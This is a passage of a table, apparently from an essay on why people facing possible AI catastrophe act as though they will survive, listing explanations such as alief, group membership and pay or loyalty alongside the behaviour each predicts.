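| Outright belief in survival | People start to consider the risk, provided they notice the stakes | Little change until the danger is on their minds | They consider the risk where it is an obvious part of the decision |
| Acceptance | They drop the assumption on purpose and can say why | They drop it first for long-term plans | Their conduct varies with the task, but their stated credence doesn't |
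| Divided mind | No change unless something links the stakes to the decision | No change from the date alone | A well-timed question closes the gap |
| Alief | Their judgment changes, but their automatic reactions don't | Their reactions change once they can see signs of danger | Vivid images frighten them without changing their credence |
| Gut that lags behind | Arguments and larger numbers have little effect | Worry jumps when the AI they expected arrives | Using a new model affects them more than reading about it |
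| Group membership | Private conduct changes little | They follow the group's response | They give higher estimates among people who share their fears |
| Pay, status and loyalty | They act only if the danger outweighs what they would lose | Pay that arrives after the date loses its pull | They speak or act differently after leaving the company |
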